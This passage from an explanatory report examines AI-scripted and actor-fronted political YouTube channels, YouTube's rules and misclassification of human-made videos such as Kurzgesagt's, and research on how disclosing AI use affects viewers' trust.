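The viewer could reasonably have accepted that Marsh exists if an established news organisation's website had linked to the channel, or if Marsh had appeared in a 2019 upload. AI would have been the likelier explanation if another speaker had used the same script earlier, or if Marsh's voice had changed between videos. Any one of these findings is enough to end the check early, unless the video asks for money or gives medical advice. For those videos, the viewer should also contact the presenter or their employer through an address found independently.

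Watching Marsh's face for another ten minutes is unlikely to help. Looking for flaws would also distract the viewer from what Marsh says about oil, as it distracted participants from the content in the eye-tracking experiment by Shi and colleagues. The viewer can look up the oil price without knowing who Marsh is.

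## What does it prove if the presenter is real?

If the five-minute check had shown that Daniel Marsh was real, it would have ruled out an invented AI presenter but not much else. A real presenter may not have written the script or checked any of its claims, and may not know who is paying for it. This was true of "William", the man at the kitchen table, who was one of the hired presenters in the "ghost creators" case.

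Digiday's *WTF is a ghost creator?* defines the marketing term "ghost creator" as someone a company hires to make content to a detailed brief, usually under a name that doesn't lead back to them. Some ghost creators never show their face, so the term isn't limited to hired presenters.

### The ghost creators network

Tani published the investigation on 2 September 2026, working with Jeremy Carrasco and Mason Broxham of Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made and coordinated content. They described about a dozen YouTube channels with over 45 million views and 90,000 comments between them. In each video, a person who appeared to be an independent commentator talked to the camera, usually about a Democratic politician's failures. Riddance analysed 622 transcripts and found that they mainly covered taxes, budget problems and businesses leaving Democratic-run states, according to TNW's *A political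 video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts*. The most frequent target was Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York.

Most of the claims in the videos concerned real events or reporting, but the titles were often false. According to one title, Mamdani was panicking over hotel closures, though the video made the opposite claim. According to another, New York's governor was refusing to approve a tax, but the governor had backed it. A viewer could have confirmed that the presenter was human and still not known whether either title was true.

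The audience was probably real too. Riddance found that many of the commenters were also active on other right-leaning channels. Broxham told Tani that the only alternative was a network of fake commenters too sophisticated for Riddance to detect.

### How the investigators traced it

The investigators first noticed that the channels repeated the same wording. Seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold", and five opened and closed their videos with the same sentences. Strangers who use the same language model might end up with the same stock phrases, but they probably wouldn't share the 304 script segments that Riddance found in both the "Omar" and "Julian" channels. Ten channels also used the same ominous music as a geopolitics channel owned by Caleb Chan, a YouTuber who had founded a company called Virelox. Strangers can license the same music, so this suggested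 a connection but didn't prove one.

The channels' mistakes were better evidence. William's profile said he was married to the presenter of another channel, Victoria Foster, and his links page led to a third, Felmon's Talk Show. The "Julian" channel had a video of "Omar" in its feed, and its host called himself Omar in a caption. Like one channel's logo left in another channel's video, these mix-ups suggest a common owner.

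"Felmon" also switched political sides. He spent the spring criticising President Trump in a button-up shirt, until the channel stopped posting in May. A few weeks later the same man, now in a T-shirt, was attacking Democrats on New York Reports, the channel behind the Wells Fargo video. His work there probably explains why some of that channel's later narration sounded human. People do change their politics, but they seldom do so within a few weeks, just as they change employers.

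The presenters' real names appeared on freelance websites. "Omar" was Kareem M. Maize, who had hundreds of positive reviews as a spokesperson for hire on Fiverr and offered to perform in an Australian accent. "William" was Frank George, an actor who had advertised massage cream and a meat thermometer. In July, Virelox had posted a casting call on the site Backstage for a spokesperson for a "news-related YouTube channel", who would supply a camera and lighting and return each video within 24 hours. Another listing offered $26 per video. Nobody has established whether George was paid that rate, but if he was, his fee for the video about Taylor Swift and Mamdani was about five cents per thousand views.

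The investigators' best evidence was a dashboard that Tani found through a Google search. It carried the name of Casgains, Chan's other company, and tracked seven channels under the label "anti-Dem", including those of William, Omar, Julian and Victoria Foster. It also showed viewers' ages and sex, listing Victoria Foster's viewers as 80% male and 80% over 55. YouTube gives such figures only to people with access to a channel's account, so a company that was merely tracking its competitors could not have got them from YouTube.

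### What the founder and the actors said

George confirmed that someone was paying him to make the videos, which he described as advertisements. He said he had taken the job through a broker and did not know whose money it was. When Tani asked for the broker's name, he answered "Casgains". He also said he found the content interesting and thought it uncovered scams, so he may well have believed what he read.

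Maize gave a different account. He admitted to "white lies" about living in New York or Canada when he was in Pennsylvania, but said that the channels were his and expressed his own views, which he called libertarian socialist. He said he used AI on some videos and paid people in the Philippines for editing and other tasks. If this is true, "Omar" was closer to a commentator with a pen name than to a hired presenter. But it doesn't explain why his channels were on the dashboard or why his scripts shared so much text with Julian's. He did not reply when Tani asked about the links between the channels. Both versions could be partly true, since an actor can agree with a script that someone else supplied.

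Chan told Tani that Virelox was an independent publisher with more than 50 scriptwriters, editors, researchers and hosts. He said it had no political clients, used no AI-generated newsreaders and had nothing to do with New York Reports. According to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026), he called the article a "hit piece" after publication but confirmed the details of the reporting. He also said he had built a studio of 97 anchors, editors and scriptwriters to expose "hypocritical socialists". In neither statement did he deny that a language model wrote or helped to write the scripts. He had earlier posted that he created two channels a day with "AI + systems, heavy emphasis on the AI part".

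The published evidence is much stronger for some parts of the story than for others.

| Claim | Main evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| "William" was an actor reading for pay | George's own statement | Documented |
| Chan's companies ran several of the channels | The dashboard, the casting calls, George's answer, Chan's later statement | Very well supported |
| All the channels in the network had one operator | Shared text and music, mixed-up links | Likely, but stronger for some channels than others |
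| A language model wrote the scripts | Repeated phrases and formulas, Chan's posts about AI | Likely, but inferred |
| The aim was advertising revenue | Chan's earlier business and posts | Plausible; Chan presents his motive as political |
| New York Reports belonged to the same operator | The same actor, similar videos | Weak; freelancers have several clients, and Chan denies it |

An AI-text detector classified the written descriptions of one William video as "100%" AI-generated, but this is evidence only about the descriptions. Riddance sells this kind of investigation to platforms and media companies, so it benefits from publicity about hidden networks. That matters little for the dashboard and the actors' statements, which don't depend on Riddance's judgement. It matters somewhat more for deciding which other channels belonged to the group.

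On 3 September YouTube said it had terminated 20 channels, the 13 in the article and seven related ones, for breaking its spam policies. It had used the same rules against the photo-montage channels in August. These rules cover repetitive and deceptive posting, so the terminations don't establish that the claims were false or that AI wrote the scripts. TNW reported that dozens of TikTok accounts were still circulating clips from the videos.

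TNW also says the presenter's real face is enough to beat YouTube's detectors, but there is no sign that a detector examined these videos and failed. An actor reading an AI-written script needs no AI label, and Riddance thinks the operators hired people for that reason. It adds that video models still struggle to generate a person talking convincingly to the camera, which would be reason enough to pay someone $26.

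### Hired readers before and after language models

YouTube channels were hiring people to read other people's political scripts well before ChatGPT. In March 2020, DFRLab's *Inauthentic YouTube channels spam partisan content from fringe sites* described at least 15 channels that the lab had investigated with the technology site CNET. Voice actors read out articles from at least five highly partisan American websites, often word for word. One channel, Gotcha News Network, had drawn more than 102 million views in three years.

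Some of these videos opened with a man on camera who welcomed viewers and asked for comments but never mentioned the subject. DFRLab concluded that he had probably recorded these greetings in advance so they could go in front of any story. A different person then read the article. In one video this narrator stumbled over "anonymity" and pronounced Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin's name as "Myookin". DFRLab describes this as a human reader's mistake, though listeners today might take it for a text-to-speech error.

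CNET traced one of the voices through Fiverr to Misrad Sulejmanovic, a 25-year-old in Bosnia who had spent a lot of time in the United States and had an American accent. *Inside a pro-Trump YouTube disinformation network that spans Vietnam to Bosnia* (Nieva, 2020) describes Sulejmanovic's own channel, where he posted cheerful reactions to geography videos for about 3,300 subscribers. He was easy to find once someone had his name, unlike the people who hired him. Three of the 15 channels showed signs of a Vietnamese-speaking operator, but DFRLab could not establish who ran them or why, or prove that the 15 were connected.

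The next examples come from Canada, after language models had become common. *‘Spam’ videos use actors to spread fake Canadian political, western separatism content*, a Canadian Press report on Global News from November 2025, identified three channels whose hosts advertised themselves elsewhere as voiceover artists or presenters. The reporters started with reverse image searches. A search on a photo of "reporter Andrew Wilson" led to the website of a Pennsylvania voiceover artist with a different surname. A search for another host led to freelance profiles and then to a personal YouTube channel with the same room in the background.

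The signs that AI had written the Canadian scripts were repetitive wording, missing sources and factual errors. One video from August 2025 referred to "Trudeau's government" about five months after Justin Trudeau had resigned. A language model trained on older text could easily make that mistake, but so could a person reusing an old script. The same video described a news conference by Alberta's premier, who was on holiday at the time. The channel's owner, Zone Media, denied using AI or automation and said it relied only on verified sources. The imaginary news conference is good evidence that it didn't rely only on verified sources, but weak evidence that it used AI or automation.

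Another of the videos gave no source for its claim that over half of people in Saskatchewan would support autonomy if the federal government kept its carbon taxes. The Canadian Press compared this with a survey in which 34% supported leaving Canada, but the survey doesn't disprove the claim, because autonomy is different from leaving.

Hired hosts may also have been good for business. When one of them first appeared, a viewer commented that seeing a face made the channel feel "less clickbaity". The hosts arrived in August 2025, a month after YouTube tightened its rules on earning money from mass-produced videos. Faceless creators have since hired hosts because of those rules, but the timing alone doesn't show why these channels did.

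YouTube terminated the three channels in October 2025, but one was back within weeks, and similar channels kept appearing. *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) described a network with nearly 40 million views that was aimed at people in Alberta, a province with an active separatist movement. The broadcaster CBC then traced some of the people on screen and behind the channels (BTPM, *Report exposes overseas YouTube misinformation network cashing in on US-Canadian tensions*, 2026). Three of the supposed Canadians were Americans, including a former professional golfer in Indiana who said he hadn't known he was part of a misinformation campaign.

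A fourth presenter really was Canadian, a voice actor from Calgary, Alberta. He thought he was applying for ordinary freelance work, and one of his audition scripts was about Alberta separatism. He heard nothing more, but the recording ended up on YouTube. A viewer could have confirmed his face, voice, nationality and home town without learning that the video was an audition tape. He told CBC that people in the Netherlands had hired him. At least one of the Dutch channel owners admitted to being behind the content, then denied it. CBC found no sign of a government campaign and concluded that the motive was money.

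The channels of 2020 saved themselves the work of writing scripts by copying them, without AI. DFRLab exposed some of this copying when it searched YouTube for the headline of an article about a Trump blimp and found four channels reading the article out. The channels' owners had stretched or squashed the picture in each thumbnail, probably to get past YouTube's filters for duplicates. Scripts from a language model are harder to trace in this way, and in the 2026 network the thumbnails, headshots and websites also appeared to be AI-generated. Only the reading still takes a person's time, and Carrasco told Digiday that the human is doing "the last mile" of an automated process.

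How much AI increased the volume is less certain. Chan claimed to have 106 YouTube accounts in April 2026 and a network of more than 500 ghost creators, but he was promoting his business and nobody has audited the figures. The channels also didn't need AI to find an audience, since Gotcha News Network alone had more than twice the views of the whole 2026 network. The clearest change is that a small company can keep many personas supplied with new scripts at once.

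### When reading someone else's script is deceptive

Television newsreaders often read words that producers wrote, and actors narrate documentaries on subjects they have never studied. This doesn't deceive viewers, because they know roughly how it works and the broadcaster puts its name to the programme. If a newsreader gets something wrong, viewers can complain to the broadcaster, which has a reputation to lose.

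The ghost creators' channels concealed that arrangement. Julian's channel described him as an "independent news reporter" based in Canada, so viewers had reason to think he chose his subjects and stood behind his conclusions. They could not see that a company was involved, so they had nobody to hold responsible except a character. Someone who heard the same complaint about Mamdani from William, Omar and Victoria could also reasonably have taken it for three people's opinions, when it may have been one script in three versions.

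Carrasco's description of hiring people and giving them fake names as "inauthentic content by definition" is too broad, because actors use stage names and many commentators use pseudonyms to protect their jobs or families. A pseudonymous writer who reads their own work hides their name but not the source of the opinions. An invented biography is more serious when it gives the audience a reason to believe the speaker. For example, an American who claims to live in Canada while discussing Canadian politics implies that they have a stake in the outcome and some first-hand knowledge.

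Even a presenter with a real name and a long public record may have a hidden backer. CJR, a magazine about journalism, reported that during the 2024 US election campaign the Justice Department alleged that Russia had been funding six influencers. They worked for Tenet Media, a Tennessee company, and had more than 20 million followers and subscribers in total, according to PolitiFact, though that total counts anyone who followed several of them more than once. They would have passed almost every test of whether a presenter exists. CJR also describes a separate network that paid influencers to spread sexual smears about Kamala Harris, including more than $20,000 to one participant over several weeks.

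Viewers can sometimes discover that a presenter is an actor by searching for the face, as the Canadian Press did. Finding a freelance profile is a good reason to search for distinctive sentences from the script and see whether another "independent" presenter has used them. The profile alone doesn't prove that someone else wrote the video, because journalists and independent creators also take paid presenting work. Finding out who paid is much harder, and in these cases it took an exposed dashboard or an actor willing to talk.

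Disclosure would remove much of the deception. If each William video had begun with a notice that an actor was reading a script from Virelox, viewers could have judged it as a company's product. But the title about the governor's tax would still have been false.

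## What happens when human-made videos are taken for AI?

People who make videos without AI can lose viewers' trust, and sometimes income, when viewers or software mistake their work for AI. The false alarm rates in the experiments described earlier suggest that these mistakes happen often.

### How a real person comes to look or sound synthetic

Isaine Blatry, a French video producer at the British broadcaster ITV News, narrates videos for TikTok in English. In *Why do some followers think our social videos are voiced by AI?*, Blatry writes that commenters asked whether the voice was real. Michael Cook, a computer scientist at King's College London, suggested that people may wonder because many synthetic voices imitate young women and because an accented voice may be less familiar to them. Al Black, who runs an agency for voice actors, pointed out that humans breathe. Editors often cut breaths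 and background noise out of a recording, which can make it sound too perfect.

These are guesses, because Blatry did not ask the commenters what they had heard. They are also hard to reconcile, because if AI voices tend to have no regional accent, as Blatry suggests, a French accent should have reassured people. A more likely explanation is that someone speaking a second language sometimes stresses an unexpected word or pronounces a name unusually, as text-to-speech programs do. Those two signs are therefore weaker evidence of AI when the narrator has an accent.

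Reading from a teleprompter can make a presenter seem artificial too, because it fixes the gaze and ties the speech to the speed of the scrolling text. Heavy editing adds to the effect, because the presenter's head jumps slightly wherever the editor cuts a pause or mistake. Some editing programs hide the jump by blending the two shots for a few frames, which can briefly warp a real mouth. Compression can then remove pores and individual hairs, making the skin look waxy.

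Some accusations of AI use are partly right. In August 2026 the YouTube presenter Hank Green apologised for overusing ChatGPT after fans accused Green of including a prompt by mistake, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘I’m mortified’*. Green is a real person with a long public record, so the fans were complaining about the words, and a presenter can't answer that complaint by proving they are human.

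### YouTube's processing of Shorts

In the summer of 2025, YouTube made some genuine videos look artificial. Since June, viewers had noticed that faces and hair in some Shorts were too neat. On 15 August, Rhett Shull, a musician with about 750,000 subscribers, published a comparison of the same Short on Instagram and YouTube. On YouTube, the guitar strings, the logo on his shirt and the details of his hair looked wrong. Windows Central's *It just looks wrong* also describes hair like a doll's, skin that was too smooth, and ears that seemed to change shape as a video played, which are the kind of errors viewers look for when checking for an AI presenter.

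Rene Ritchie, who speaks for YouTube to creators, replied on 20 August, "No GenAI, no upscaling." He said YouTube was running an experiment on selected Shorts, using "traditional machine learning technology" to reduce blur and noise and make the picture clearer, much as a modern phone does while recording. Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025) reports that a YouTube spokesperson, Allison Toh, also told The Atlantic that the company had not used generative AI.

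Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, objected that machine learning is a branch of AI and that YouTube chose the term to obscure this. He also rejected the comparison with phones, because people can decide which features of their own phone to turn on, while YouTube had altered creators' work without asking them.

Both sides could be right about the technology. A program that removes noise has to estimate the clean picture, so it can add texture that the camera never recorded, but it doesn't invent a speaker or an event. The people in these videos cared less about what the process was called than about the impression it gave viewers. Shull said that if he had come across an altered Short by the comedians Rhett & Link, he would have assumed they were using AI. YouTube's statements did not give the number of Shorts it had processed, and nobody seems to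 have measured how many viewers were misled. A viewer who suspects a Short from that summer can look for the same clip on another platform before concluding from smooth skin that it is AI-generated.

### The "inauthentic content" rule

Creators whose videos are mistaken for AI can get unpleasant comments from viewers, and YouTube can also stop paying them. YouTube's best-known rule against AI slop predates the recent surge in AI videos and also applies to human work. On 15 July 2025, YouTube renamed its rule on "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content". It called this a minor update to clarify that the rule covered mass-produced videos, which already could not earn money. The new name was misleading, because the rule was about repetition and had little to do with whether a presenter was real.

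In July 2026 YouTube replaced the single category with three:

- generic or repetitive content, which looks as if the maker used a template
- unsatisfying or off-putting content, which relies on shock or emotional manipulation
- AI personas that pose as human experts, such as the AI "doctors" mentioned earlier.

A spokesperson said that the rules had not changed, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said the same. Yet the version of the page online in June 2026 mentioned neither AI personas nor emotional manipulation, so even creators who had read it carefully could have been surprised.

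None of the three categories excludes a video because its maker stays off screen, and YouTube explicitly allows creators to use AI to edit a script or make a background. Dellinger (2026) reports in *YouTube Cracks Down on ‘Off-Putting Content’ and AI Slop* that Halprin told creators AI can help them produce more good videos but also makes "content farming" easier. The rule does exclude slideshows with little or no narrative, commentary or educational value, even if a person made every slide. A creator who has lost income and truthfully says they never used AI may therefore still have broken the rule.

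The usual penalty is the loss of earnings. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* points out that videos in these categories can stay online if they follow YouTube's separate Community Guidelines. YouTube can also withhold money a channel has already earned, and it terminates channels only in "exceptional circumstances". It removes videos that break the Community Guidelines, which include the rules against spam.

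YouTube's reviewers don't watch every video on a channel and may concentrate on its main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, those with the most viewing time, and the titles, thumbnails and descriptions. In the June version of the page, YouTube warned that the whole channel could lose its income because of some offending videos. A faceless channel with a few popular videos made from a template and many careful but little-watched explainers could therefore make a worse impression than it deserves.

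### The 16 channels of January 2026

Constantin reports that YouTube terminated 16 channels in January 2026 under its inauthentic content rule. Together, the channels had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, and earned an estimated $10 million a year.

Kapwing, a video software company, found that 16 channels on its list of AI slop channels were gone. According to the Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV, some had disappeared completely, while others still existed but had lost all their videos. An outsider can't tell from an empty channel whether YouTube or the owner deleted the videos. Which rule YouTube applied is also uncertain. Its inauthentic content rule mostly governs payment, and Samaa TV reports that many people believe YouTube used its spam systems.

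Kapwing's list included Bandar Apna Dost, a large Indian channel with an estimated advertising income of over $4 million a year. The channel still had more than 400 videos online after the removals, Palazon notes in *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"*. There is no sign that any of the 16 channels was human-made, so the removals are evidence that YouTube acted against some AI slop, but not that it punished honest creators by mistake.

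### Faceless creators

The complaints about mistakes come mainly from people who run faceless channels. In June 2026 The Hollywood Reporter reported that some of them were hiring inexpensive on-camera hosts on the freelance sites Fiverr and Upwork because they believed YouTube now preferred videos with a human face. Constantin quotes the creator Doctor NOS from that article, who has 1.7 million subscribers and appears on camera. Doctor NOS said that "most" people who made the same content without showing their face were losing their income.

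This evidence is testimony, and Doctor NOS's is about other people's channels. Constantin makes the stronger claim that YouTube has tuned its recommendations to favour faces, but cites no statement from YouTube and no measurement. Creators' willingness to pay for hosts shows that they believe in a preference for faces, but it doesn't establish that the preference exists.

Falling views are also weak evidence, because they can have many causes. From about 10 August 2025, many technology channels lost views from desktop computers. *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy* (Geerling, 2025) reports that some creators blamed the end of the summer holidays or channels losing their appeal, while others thought so many simultaneous drops pointed to a change at YouTube. A channel owner who had switched to a faceless format that month could easily have blamed the format for the drop.

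A fair test would compare faceless and on-camera channels that cover the same subjects and upload equally often, before and after YouTube changed its enforcement, but nobody seems to have published one. Constantin reports that faceless channels on specialised educational subjects have held up better than those on broad topics. If YouTube were simply penalising the absence of a face, both kinds should have suffered. A penalty for repetitive videos would better explain the difference, though specialised channels may also just have more loyal viewers.

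YouTube's published rule on reused content, which covers borrowed clips, gives faceless creators firmer grounds for complaint. Its examples of what may earn money include videos that mainly feature the uploader, and borrowed material in which the uploader is visible or explains what they added. If reviewers cannot clearly tell that the uploader made the content, the whole channel may lose its income. Someone who narrates stock footage off screen therefore has to explain a contribution that they could largely prove by appearing in the corner of the picture.

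YouTube says it objects to repetitive and manipulative videos, not to AI or to faceless ones. It has not published figures on how many human-made channels have lost income by mistake, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Kurzgesagt

The best-documented mistake involves Kurzgesagt, an animated science channel that started in 2013 and has more than 25 million subscribers. Kotzer (2026) reports in *YouTube Mistakenly Penalizes Popular Science Channel Kurzgesagt For AI-Generated Slop* that the channel announced on X on 31 July 2026 that YouTube's automatic tools had wrongly classified its videos as AI slop. The team had asked YouTube for an explanation after the channel's views fluctuated strangely for some time and a video about microscopic "superpredators" then did extremely badly.

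Tagliaferri (2026) reports in *Kurzgesagt accusato erroneamente di creare spazzatura IA da YouTube* that the channel suspected a fault because the video had the worst result since 2013, although clicks, viewing time and reactions were all better than average. If YouTube stops recommending a video to strangers, most of the remaining viewers are fans, who click more readily and watch for longer. The pattern therefore fits reduced recommendations, but it doesn't show that the video would otherwise have been a success.

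YouTube's answer to Kurzgesagt is stronger evidence, though it is known only through the channel. Kurzgesagt says its contacts at YouTube were "amazingly helpful" and confirmed that the system had flagged the video. Tubefilter's *Have you heard?* (2026) reported in mid-August that YouTube had corrected the error, "at least for now". Kurzgesagt took the video down itself and promised to upload a revised version.

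The flag was probably separate from YouTube's automatic AI labels. Those labels are for photorealistic content, and YouTube says they don't by themselves affect recommendations. A creator with no labeled videos can therefore still lose most of their audience because of a different system.

The cause of the error is unclear. Kotzer notes that Kurzgesagt's flat, minimalist style has become very common, including in the output of AI models. People also imitate the channel directly. Kottke's *AI and the Necessary Pain of Creation* (December 2026) describes AI-made lookalikes of its videos and the channel's dismayed response. A detector trained on many such imitations could easily flag the original, but YouTube has not confirmed this explanation.

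Kotzer reports that other channels have since said YouTube suppressed their videos too. Some mistakes are inevitable at YouTube's scale. People upload more than 20 million videos a day, according to Tubefilter. If 16 million of them were human-made and YouTube wrongly flagged 0.1% of those, it would make 16,000 such mistakes a day.

### "Does this feel like AI slop?"

On 17 March 2026 YouTube began showing some viewers a pop-up that asks whether a video feels like "AI slop". They can answer on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions* (2026) links the pop-up to a January letter in which YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content.

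YouTube can learn from the answers how a video strikes the people who respond. If a channel's ratings suddenly worsen, it has probably changed in a way its viewers dislike, which is useful to know whatever the cause. But the question combines AI and quality, so viewers may answer "not at all" for an entirely generated video they enjoy, or "extremely" for a hand-drawn one that bores them. The wording also suggests AI to viewers who had not thought of it.

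Collecting more ratings does not solve this. With 1,000 ratings, chance would shift a percentage by only about three points either way, but a prejudice that many viewers share would remain. If a quarter of viewers mistake a French accent for a synthetic voice, about 250 of the 1,000 ratings will reflect that mistake. Political opponents of a channel could also choose "extremely" regardless of who made the video.

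YouTube could estimate the false alarm rate by asking the same question about videos from before 2022, few of which can be AI-made. It has not said whether it does this, or whether bad ratings can reduce a video's reach or income. Users on X suspect that YouTube collects the ratings to train its own video generators to make less obvious slop. Google could use them that way, but the posts contain no evidence that it does, and YouTube had not publicly addressed the theory when Constantin wrote about it in June.

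### How a creator can contest a mistake

If YouTube wrongly adds an AI label to a video, the creator can usually correct it in YouTube Studio, the site where creators manage their videos, unless it is one of the permanent labels described earlier. If YouTube takes away a channel's income, it promises to tell the owner in writing and explain the options. Members of its revenue-sharing programme can also contact a support team.

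A loss of recommendations is harder to contest because the creator may not know about it. Kurzgesagt found out by studying its own figures and asking people it knew at YouTube. vidIQ, a company that analyses channels' performance, warned that smaller creators would struggle to notice such an error and to get help. vidIQ has an interest in creators worrying about their figures, but its warning is hard to dispute because a channel with 300 views per video can lose half of them by chance.

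Creators who want to show how they made a video need records from before the accusation. Each kind of record proves something different.

| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited camera footage, with the failed takes | A camera filmed this person saying these words | Who wrote the words |
| Unedited narration, with retakes and room noise | A person read the script aloud | Where the pictures came from |
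| Project file with separate layers and cuts | Somebody assembled or drew the video step by step | Whether AI generated individual pictures |
| Script drafts with notes and sources | Somebody researched and revised the text | Whether a chatbot suggested parts of it |
| Licences and links for borrowed clips | The clips are real footage from a known source | Whether they show the event in the narration |

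Anyone can change the date on a file on their own computer, but a version history kept by an online writing service, or a draft emailed to a colleague, is harder to backdate. Failed takes are also useful evidence because, although an AI user could generate one convincing blooper, it would take a lot of work to fake an hour of rejected footage that matches the finished video in every detail.

Reviewers may not see evidence that creators keep on their own computers. YouTube says that reviewers judging whether a creator made a video may look at the channel's videos, titles and descriptions. Creators can use those places to explain how they work, either by saying in each description who wrote and narrated the video or by uploading a short video of the work in progress. Those who want to stay anonymous can film their hands, the microphone or the editing screen.

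Viewers who suspect a small channel of using AI can ask how its owner made a particular video. A specific answer with a few seconds of raw footage is good evidence that a person made it, but a creator who has no raw footage may have deleted it because unedited video takes up a lot of space.

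## Has the flood of AI explainers lowered trust in creator channels?

AI explainers have probably lowered some viewers' trust in some channels, but nobody seems to have published a measurement that would show it. Articles on the subject usually quote figures about something else. People who worry about fakes can still trust the news, people who distrust the news can still trust a creator they watch every evening, and people can keep watching a channel they don't believe. There is less evidence about trust in particular channels than about any of these other attitudes and habits.

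### What surveys have asked

YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026*. Concern about misinformation had risen, and trust in news had fallen to 37%, the lowest since the survey began measuring it in 2015. In the United States, 65% of respondents were concerned about what is real or fake on the internet and only 25% trusted the news, according to EMARKETER's *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach*.

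These figures don't show that AI video caused the fall in trust. The 37% covers news in general, including newspapers and broadcasters, so it could have fallen even if nobody had watched an AI explainer. Interest in news has also declined in many countries, and politics and the media have changed in many ways besides AI since 2015. To link the fall to AI video, researchers would have to show that people who watched a lot of it lost more trust than similar people who didn't. Falling trust may even increase creator viewing, since people who have stopped trusting newspapers have a reason to look for a creator instead.

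About 27% of respondents worldwide get news from independent creators or influencers every week, though only 3% rely on them alone. EMARKETER concludes from the US figures that convenience outweighs people's worries. But people may worry about strangers' videos and not about those from creators they follow. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Companies have surveyed people about AI video more directly. In December 2025 the company Story Radius released a survey of 512 US adults, described in Rewind 101.9's *New National Survey Finds Americans Are Turning Against AI-Generated Video*. More than eight in ten said that AI-generated videos pull them out of the story at least sometimes. Almost half said they would use social media less, or stop, if most videos in their feeds were AI-generated. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about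 four percentage points. The larger problem is that respondents were predicting how they would use social media in a situation they had not yet faced, and such predictions are often wrong.

EMARKETER's *YouTube juggles genAI tools and crackdown on AI slop* also states the condition in that question differently. It gives the figure as 49% and says these people would cut back if AI content "increased in their feeds". An increase from 5% to 10% would meet that condition, but that is far from a feed in which most videos are AI-generated.

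Briefly's *Enthusiasm for AI-generated creator content is plummeting* reports another industry survey, in which the share of consumers enthusiastic about AI-generated creator work fell from 60% in 2023 to 26% in 2025. In the same survey, 38% said AI can improve the quality of content, and 40% of people aged 25 to 34 preferred content enhanced with AI. A drop in enthusiasm doesn't necessarily mean a drop in trust, since someone may have been excited by the novelty in 2023 and be bored with it now without believing any creator less.

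Google published a more positive figure in a 2026 marketing report, in which 78% of YouTube viewers call YouTube the most trusted video platform. Google owns YouTube and sells advertising on it. Viewers were also comparing platforms, so YouTube could stay in first place even if trust in all of them fell.

No 2026 survey seems to have asked people whether they trust a channel they watch less because they suspect that its narration is synthetic.

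### What people go on watching

Viewing figures suggest that many people accept AI-made video. Search Engine Journal describes networks such as Super Recipes and SuperYummy, which put AI voiceovers on recipe footage and have passed 1 million subscribers and 400 million views. The channels that Kapwing classed as posting only AI slop had billions of views. Viewers also subscribed to AI pundits whose videos carried a label.

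View counts don't measure trust in a channel. Someone watching a recipe can see the ingredients and test the result by cooking it, so the narrator hardly matters, but most viewers can't check news or history this way. View counts also don't show whether viewers knew about the AI and accepted it. The channel True Crime Case Files presented more than 150 AI-generated murder stories as fact, and one about an invented crime in Colorado had nearly 2 million views before 404 Media exposed it. Many of those viewers presumably believed the story and would have minded a great deal if they had known AI generated it.

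View totals also never go down. A channel can lose half its regular audience and still gain views every day from strangers YouTube recommends it to.

### Why admitting to AI use lowers trust

Experiments can isolate the effect of knowing that somebody used AI. The best-known are the 13 in Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025), all preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. Participants judged people or companies that either disclosed using AI for a task or didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, puts the total number of participants at more than 5,000, while *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) puts it at more than 3,000.

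Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These percentages are drops in average trust ratings, not shares of people who stopped trusting. According to Glessmer's (2025) blog post on the paper, the grading experiment also had a version in which the professor disclosed help from a human teaching assistant, which helps separate the effect of using AI from the effect of delegating the work.

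Trust fell even when the person disclosing AI use said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the result. The drop in trust was smaller among people who liked technology, and it was largest when someone else exposed the AI use.

These results give creators an incentive not to disclose their use of AI. If being exposed reduces trust twice as much as disclosing does, a creator who stays silent loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. For a good synthetic voice, it may be well below that. The penalty therefore falls mainly on honest creators. Inconsistent labelling makes this worse. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads with standard provenance signals received a label. A creator who discloses may therefore appear next to unlabelled AI videos that seem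 to be human work.

Schilke and Reimann's follow-up study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, explains the penalty through three impressions. Someone who discloses AI use seems to be doing the job in an unusual way, which makes people wonder whether that person is putting in enough effort and whether the result reflects their own judgement. The results of an experiment in which participants read about someone who did or did not disclose AI use fitted this sequence, and so did those of a replication.

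The interviews behind the theory are less convincing. Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance who uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, then asked the 76 who had concerns how this might conflict with what is "seen as common practice". Several answered that it wasn't common practice, which may only repeat the question. The remaining 54, about 42%, had no concerns about the acquaintance's disclosure.

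The explanation fits YouTube well, because people who follow a personal channel often value the creator's effort and judgement, and a synthetic narrator casts doubt on both, even if the creator spent a week on the script. But these experiments were about workplaces, advertisements and design, and participants mostly judged people they had never met. A creator with ten years of good videos might lose less trust than a stranger, because viewers have other evidence of the creator's effort, or might lose more, because viewers expected more.

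The penalty may also fade. The researchers say in an article for the University of Arizona that disclosure may seem less suspect as AI becomes more common and reliable. The penalty should then shrink if it arises because AI use seems unusual, but it could last much longer if it arises because people think AI saves effort.

### Whether more detail helps

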